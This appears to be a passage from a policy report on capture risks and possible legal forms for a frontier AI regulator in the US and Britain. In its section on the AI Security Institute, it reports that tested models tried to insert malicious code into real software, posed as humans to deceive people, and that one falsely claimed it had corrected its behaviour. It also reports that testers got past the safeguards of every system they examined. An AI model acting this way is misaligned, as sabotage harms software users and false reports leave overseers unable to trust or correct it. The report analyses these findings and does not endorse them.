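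The industry also helps write the standards that others will use to judge it. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the European committee that drafts technical standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies. Those standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, and many of the companies do not develop frontier models. In Britain, Burnham has asked developers to work with the AI Security Institute on new international standards, which the institute is to describe before the next G20 meeting (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). For now, developers set many of the limits themselves. The Commons business committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge whether their own models meet them (Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls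 for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) provides the earliest systematic evidence on capture in this field. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy and asked how developers might influence it. The experts worried most that companies would secure weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some public goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine companies' control of information.

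These interviews are useful for deciding where to look for capture, but they record what informed people believed. They do not measure whether any policy changed, so they cannot meet Carpenter and Moss's test. In 2024 the United States also had hardly any regulator of frontier AI to capture, so the experts were mostly describing influence over whether one would be created.

Later events fit their emphasis. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law. This is good evidence of intent, which is often the hardest part of a capture claim to establish. But New York passed the law, and the industry is divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports stronger rules, and its chief executive, Dario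 Amodei, took only hours to endorse Burnham's call for international safeguards. Amodei says the technology is becoming dangerous. Stigler's followers would suspect a large company of wanting rules that burden smaller rivals, and his support for regulation is compatible with both explanations.

### Findings that embarrassed developers

The findings Britain's institute has published are the best evidence against capture. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its staff took about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new version of ChatGPT. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* reports the institute's August 2026 disclosure that models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried during its tests to insert malicious code into real software and had posed as humans to deceive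 people. One model claimed to have corrected its behaviour when it had not.

A captured institute would have had good reason to keep this quiet, since both companies supplied the models. But the developers may not have minded much, because reports of dangerous abilities can also advertise how powerful a model is, and companies use the institute's findings to repair their safeguards. A test showing that a developer had misled the public about a model would be harder for both the institute and the developer.

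The institute is more careful when its findings touch on government policy. Its first report on trends in frontier AI found that its testers could get past the safeguards of every system they had examined. It also recorded progress. Testers took minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later model. The government's announcement, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, emphasised the "huge strides" and said the report was not meant to recommend policies. Leaving policy to ministers is reasonable, but it also means the institute avoids saying in public whether the voluntary system it depends on is good enough.

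In late November 2026, the institute warned Prime Minister Burnham in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it called itself "highly uncertain" about this (Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026)). The warning shows some independence from the companies, since few developers would want a government body to tell a prime minister that their safety measures might be inadequate. It is much weaker evidence of independence from ministers, because Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on the day he was calling for an international agreement on AI, and it helped him make his case.

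Outsiders are unlikely to learn of a letter that did not help. No law requires the institute to publish its results, and strict non-disclosure agreements stop its staff from discussing them. Mint reports that some staff privately express fears about new models and that many want the government to intervene more.

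## Which legal form would make a frontier AI regulator autonomous?

No proposed legal form would make a regulator of frontier AI developers independent of everyone. An office inside a department depends on ministers, while a private body depends more on developers. A separate public regulator can be fairly independent of both in Britain or France, where parliament can protect its leaders from dismissal. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress mostly cannot give regulators' leaders that protection, and several influential Americans want a private regulator instead.

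### An office in the Commerce Department

In July 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would put the regulator inside the US Commerce Department. Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) that the commerce secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private organisations that check developers. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the secretary would hold the power to suspend a model in an emergency. An under secretary who found a dangerous model would therefore have to persuade the secretary to suspend it.

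*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates the under secretary's position in a single line of its definitions. This matters because the bill gives the new official 180 days to write three sets of rules, and one line leaves little room to settle how long the official serves, who staffs the office or what it may spend.

Trahan's revision of November 2026 would create an Office of AI Security in the department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The Senate could reject a candidate too close to developers. Confirmation would also make it harder for a president to fire the head and install a permanent replacement, though an acting official could run the office in the meantime.

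Another change, to how the bill treats state laws, may matter more for autonomy. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The president cannot dismiss a state attorney general, so those laws provide a backup if a federal regulator stops enforcing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the revised bill would override only state laws less strict than its own rules. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

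The best argument for placing the regulator in the Commerce Department is that Commerce already houses the federal testing centre, whose staff know how to examine models. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, adds that a president can now fire the leaders of independent agencies as well, so a federal regulator's attitude will change with the party in power wherever Congress places the agency. He concedes that Commerce traditionally promotes industry.

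That concession is a serious problem. A department can influence its inspectors without an order from the president, through their promotions and their daily contact with colleagues who are trying to help the same companies. Commerce's record on computer chips shows the conflict. Lau and colleagues write that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents spent months investigating one of Nvidia's customers for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department.

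This does not prove capture. A department spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure, and referring a smuggling case to prosecutors can be a way of taking it more seriously. In November Commerce put the customer on its export blacklist. But the same department was responsible for both restricting the chips and helping American companies sell abroad, and an AI office would face similar pressures.

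Canada's government proposed a similar arrangement in its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022. The industry minister, whose job was to help Canadian technology firms grow, could have named one of his officials as AI commissioner and chosen which of his powers to hand over. Critics doubted that such an official would stand up to companies the minister was courting. The government replied that the commissioner would build up expertise inside the department while the technology was still changing. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

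### Asking a judge to stop a model

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would also make Commerce responsible, but would let a court decide whether to stop a model. Under the procedure described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, an evaluator registered with the department would periodically assess a developer and its models. If the evaluator saw a danger that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, it would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who could halt the release. No other federal agency could order a halt.

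The president cannot fire a federal judge, so this is the only American public-sector proposal that gives the final decision to someone firmly protected from dismissal. A judge would also be a useful check on political action against a developer, such as the export controls on Claude Fable 5, which officials lifted after informal negotiations.

The protection covers only unjustified halts, because a judge can refuse a halt but cannot start a case. A commerce secretary who wanted a model on the market could therefore decline to seek a halt, and the rule against halts by other agencies would then stop anyone else in the federal government from intervening.

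The bill also lets a developer pay its evaluator, as long as the payment does not affect the evaluator's independence. That condition is hard to enforce. A lawfully paid evaluator already has a reason to please the developer, because it hopes to keep the contract next year, so the developer does not need the wasteful covert payments in Laffont and Tirole's model.

### A public regulator separate from the testers

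*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal right to test AI models or power to stop them. On 18 November 2026 the committee proposed dividing the work of regulating AI among three bodies. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence. According to the Society for Computers and Law, a new statutory regulator would enforce the limits, with power to pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service in use.

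The report's summary does not specify the regulator's legal form. "Statutory" means only that an Act of Parliament would create it. The Act could set up a corporation like Britain's nuclear regulator, or give powers to an authority that remains legally part of the state.

This division has a good democratic argument behind it. Nobody elected the regulator, so it should not decide alone how much danger the public must tolerate. The committee wants government to make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them. Keeping the institute out of enforcement may also help it, because developers might speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them.

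But a minister who sets the limits can steer individual cases, as Canada's cabinet did when it used a general directive to press its nuclear regulator over Chalk River. With so few frontier developers, a British minister could raise a risk threshold just enough to let one company's model through. Burnham has since announced an AI cabinet committee, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the committee is meant to unlock AI's opportunities as well as manage the technology safely. If it set the thresholds, its ministers would weigh growth against the limits the regulator has to enforce.

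The regulator's reliance on the institute is another weakness. The institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, so ministers could hold back the engineers that the regulator needed to prove its case. Austria's data protection commission had the same problem with its borrowed staff. Two earlier proposals would deal with it in opposite ways:

- The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* would make the AI Security Institute an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, and opposes turning it into a regulator.
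- ControlAI, a campaign group, would turn the institute itself into an independent regulator, under the science department.

ControlAI's plan would keep the testers and the enforcers together, so the regulator would not have to rely on another body's evidence. But developers might cooperate less with the existing institute, at least until it had a legal right to access their models. The Tony Blair Institute's plan fits better with the committee's, because a regulator could rely more safely on testers whom ministers did not manage. Britain would then need two independent bodies and enough specialists for both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the existing institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and dividing its staff could slow that work.

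In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a federal agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has no separate legal personality, so a copy of it would have none either. The attraction of the nuclear model is licensing. A company that needs a licence gains nothing if the regulator fails to decide, whereas a regulator that can only halt models after the fact has to collect evidence and act in time.

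The main objection to copying the NRC is that President Trump could probably dismiss an AI commission's members at will, as he did with an NRC commissioner in 2025. If the commission licensed models, the president could then also hold up a company he disliked by dismissing any member who voted to approve its model.

### A private regulator on FINRA's model

American securities brokers have to join and fund FINRA, a private regulator that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. FINRA examines brokers' records and punishes brokers that break its rules. They can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can change them. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

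On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Under his plan, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Three days after his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a FINRA-style regulator, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to design and which would report to the SEC.

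Thomas had suggested the same model in April and has worked it out in the most detail. His main argument is that the president can fire the members of a public commission but can neither appoint nor remove the governors of a private corporation. Thomas would give the governors staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove a member. A president who wanted weaker testing could not simply replace the people in charge, as he can at the NRC.

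This would be real protection, but government officials would still have several other ways to control the board. In Thomas's design, the supervising agency can:

- veto new independent governors;
- approve or reject the budget;
- edit the rules, or write its own if the private body fails to respond to a request;
- hear appeals, and punish the body for failing to enforce.

The president can fire the people who run that agency, so a president who cannot dismiss the board could still use the agency to refuse the board's budget or overturn its decisions. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to listed subjects and require it to give reasons that a court could review. These limits would help by making interference slower and more visible, but the board would still be much less free than his argument about dismissal implies.

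Courts may require a private regulator's government supervisor to be involved in the decisions where independence matters most. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion would have put the firm out of business and a private body could not do that on its own authority. An order to withdraw a company's main AI model could have similar consequences. If the same reasoning applied, the order would have to wait for review by officials whom the president can remove at will.

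Some lawyers think the FINRA model is unlawful. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA enforces federal law, which only properly appointed officers of the United States may do. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint such officers, in many cases with the Senate's consent. FINRA's governors are not appointed this way. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument in a court case about FINRA.

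Accepting the objection would mean abolishing FINRA as well as any AI body copied from it, and courts may hesitate to undo a system that Congress began in the 1930s. But the reasoning in *Slaughter* helps Morgan, because the majority looked at what power an agency exercises. The obvious repair is to have the president appoint the governors, but they would then look more like public officers whom he could dismiss. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that Amtrak, a railway company that its statute described as private, was part of the government for purposes of free speech, partly because the government permanently controlled most appointments to its board. An AI board would therefore have to be public enough to enforce the law while remaining private enough to avoid the president's control, and nobody can be sure that courts would accept such an arrangement.

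### Who would pay, and who would choose the board?

Industry funding is the other main worry. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. They would allow developers to fund shared testing equipment, but not the writing of safety standards. They also want companies to commit money and model access together for several years, so that companies can't quietly withdraw either one after a critical report.

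Thomas proposes a charge on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits set by statute. For example, a charge of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of computing would raise $100 million. No developer could withhold its share, which removes most of the danger that bank supervisors face when banks can take their fees elsewhere. Some danger remains because Google both develops models and sells computing power, so it would have reason to lobby over the limits.

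The money would let a private body match developers' salaries. Thomas assumes that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, so ten would cost about as much as the federal testing centre's whole annual budget. Britain's institute manages with lower salaries, so a regulator may not have to match developers' pay, but it probably has to pay more than ordinary civil service rates.

The board's composition is harder to get right. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. But each new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the sitting independents and a majority of the industry governors. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate by withholding support. Thomas thinks this would produce independent governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let the industry keep rejecting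 anyone likely to be troublesome. Nguyen and colleagues warn that FINRA's critics already see a "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually change the board's priorities.

FINRA also regulates thousands of firms and depends little on any one of them. Thomas's threshold for membership, a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, would cover only a handful of developers. He expects them to want their rivals inspected, and he is probably right when rules hurt one company more than another. But they share an interest in quick approvals and in rules that are expensive for newcomers. Stigler thought most regulation existed to burden newcomers in this way. Thomas guards against such rules by letting the supervisor, not the members, set the threshold.

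A private AI regulator would face the same complaint about accountability that Peirce makes about FINRA. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies in Europe and Asia would accept international standards from an American body funded by American companies, and they propose reserving seats on it for allied governments and public interest groups.

### Competing private regulators

In a different private model, several licensed regulators would compete. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy regulation from one of them, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025, in which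 developers certified by a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models.

The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea with its licensed verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for the approach, argues that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology that changes so fast. Competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress. A company would also gain less from capturing its verifier, because the government could license another.

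The main objection is that a developer will choose the verifier least likely to cause it trouble, as Countrywide did with its supervisors. The threat of losing a licence is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the government can tell a lenient verifier from a strict one, which it usually cannot do when disasters are rare. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 1 per cent chance. After five years, the strict verifier has a 99.5 per cent chance of a clean record, but the lenient one still has a 95 per cent chance.

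The government would therefore have to examine the verifiers' work directly, which requires the kind of public experts that the model was meant to replace. Reports of near misses could help, since near misses are more common than disasters, but many of these reports come from developers' own employees. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill let employees report incidents without protecting them from losing their jobs, although an earlier bill had included such protection. Even Fathom wanted the government to have more ways to make a developer fix a problem before a catastrophe was imminent.

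Ball's version has another drawback. Lawsuits put pressure on a company even if no minister or regulator acts, and his plan gives up some of that pressure in exchange for certification.

The proposals differ most clearly in what each would need in order to stop a dangerous model:

| Proposal | Who can dismiss the regulator's leaders? | What a halt would need | Likeliest route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
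| Office in Commerce (July bill) | The president and the commerce secretary | An emergency order from the secretary | The department's interest in exports |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The president | An application by Commerce and a judge's agreement | Evaluators whom developers pay |
| Separate British regulator | Depends on the Act | The regulator's own order, within limits set by ministers | Dependence on the institute for evidence |
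| American commission on the nuclear model | The president, probably at will | A refusal or suspension of a licence | Political pressure for quick approvals |
| Private body on FINRA's model | Its own board | Its own decision, probably after the supervisor's review | Industry vetoes over independent governors |
| Competing private verifiers | Their owners or boards | Action by the government | Developers choosing lenient verifiers |

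### The strongest regulator without legal personality

A legislature could combine the best protections in a single statute without making the regulator a legal person. Such a statute might contain these clauses:

| Clause | What it guards against | Would it work in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Five members serve single, staggered seven-year terms. Only incapacity or serious misconduct justifies removal | Dismissal, and the hope of reappointment | The terms would, but the removal protection probably would not |
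| Nobody outside may give instructions on an individual case. General risk limits need a vote of parliament and cannot affect cases already under way | Orders from ministers, and limits written for one company | Against a cabinet secretary, yes; against the president, probably not |
| The regulator keeps a compulsory levy that the statute fixes for five years | Budget cuts, and bargaining over fees | Yes, if the leaders choose to collect it |
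| The regulator sets its own pay. Staff wait two years, on partial pay, before joining a developer whose model they assessed | Shortages of staff, and job offers | Yes |
| The regulator may test any frontier model, including one that a company uses only internally, and developers may not punish employees who talk to it | Dependence on what companies choose to reveal | Yes |
| The regulator publishes its findings and reasons within 30 days, including reasons for not acting | Quiet pressure, and decisions that officials avoid in advance | Mostly, though the president controls classified information |
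| The regulator's own lawyers defend its decisions | A government that concedes a developer's lawsuit | Congress can authorise this, but the president could dismiss the regulator's leaders |

The ban on instructions needs the most careful drafting. A ban that covered only instructions in individual cases would not have stopped Canada's directive, which never named Chalk River. Requiring a parliamentary vote on general instructions and exempting pending cases from them would make it much harder to target one company with a general rule.

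The duty to explain inaction is unusual, since regulators normally publish only the orders they issue. It matters because a captured regulator does most of its damage by failing to issue orders. If staff found a dangerous ability in a model and the members still allowed its release, the public would learn why. Some findings would be too dangerous to publish in full. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving the developer confidential findings and classifying the details of dangerous abilities. They want these categories defined from the start, because governments tend to widen secrecy when its limits are undefined.

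The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the US Treasury Department that supervises national banks, already has some of these features. It sets its own pay and is funded by fees from banks, and the treasury secretary may not delay its rules or intervene in its cases. It is a partial counterexample to Thomas's claim that Congress could in theory give a direct regulator the advantages of a private one but never has. Thomas's argument is stronger on salaries, since Congress is unlikely to let civil servants earn $1 million.

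American law now rules out protection from dismissal, the clause on which the others depend. Congress can stop a cabinet secretary from interfering, but the president can dismiss the regulator's members and appoint people who will do what the president wants without being told. Secure funding doesn't solve this, because the new leaders can decline the money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting head told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the next quarter.

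Appointing a more junior official, whose protection from removal *Slaughter* left undecided, probably would not solve the problem either. In 2020 the Court described the existing exception as covering officers with limited duties and no power to make policy, and an official who writes an industry's safety rules hardly fits that description.

Congress might do better to divide the regulator in two. One office could test models and publish the results, while a separate agency under the president kept the power to halt models. The testing office could resemble the GAO, whose head has a 15-year term and can be removed early only by Congress. It might keep that protection under *Slaughter* if it only investigated and informed Congress. The president could still tell the agency to do nothing, but the public would already have the findings. It is unclear whether courts would treat the right to demand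 a company's model as investigation or as enforcement of the law.

Trump would have to sign a statute of this kind, which would limit his own control, or Congress would have to override his veto. An override takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to vote with them.

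Britain has fewer legal obstacles because Parliament could pass every clause in the table, although a later Parliament could repeal them. Legal personality would still help a little. An incorporated regulator would keep its staff and contracts if ministers abolished its parent department, and could more easily sue the Treasury for withholding its levy. It would also have some protection against instructions that the drafters forgot to ban.

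An American public corporation would gain similar practical advantages, but the president could probably still dismiss its members.
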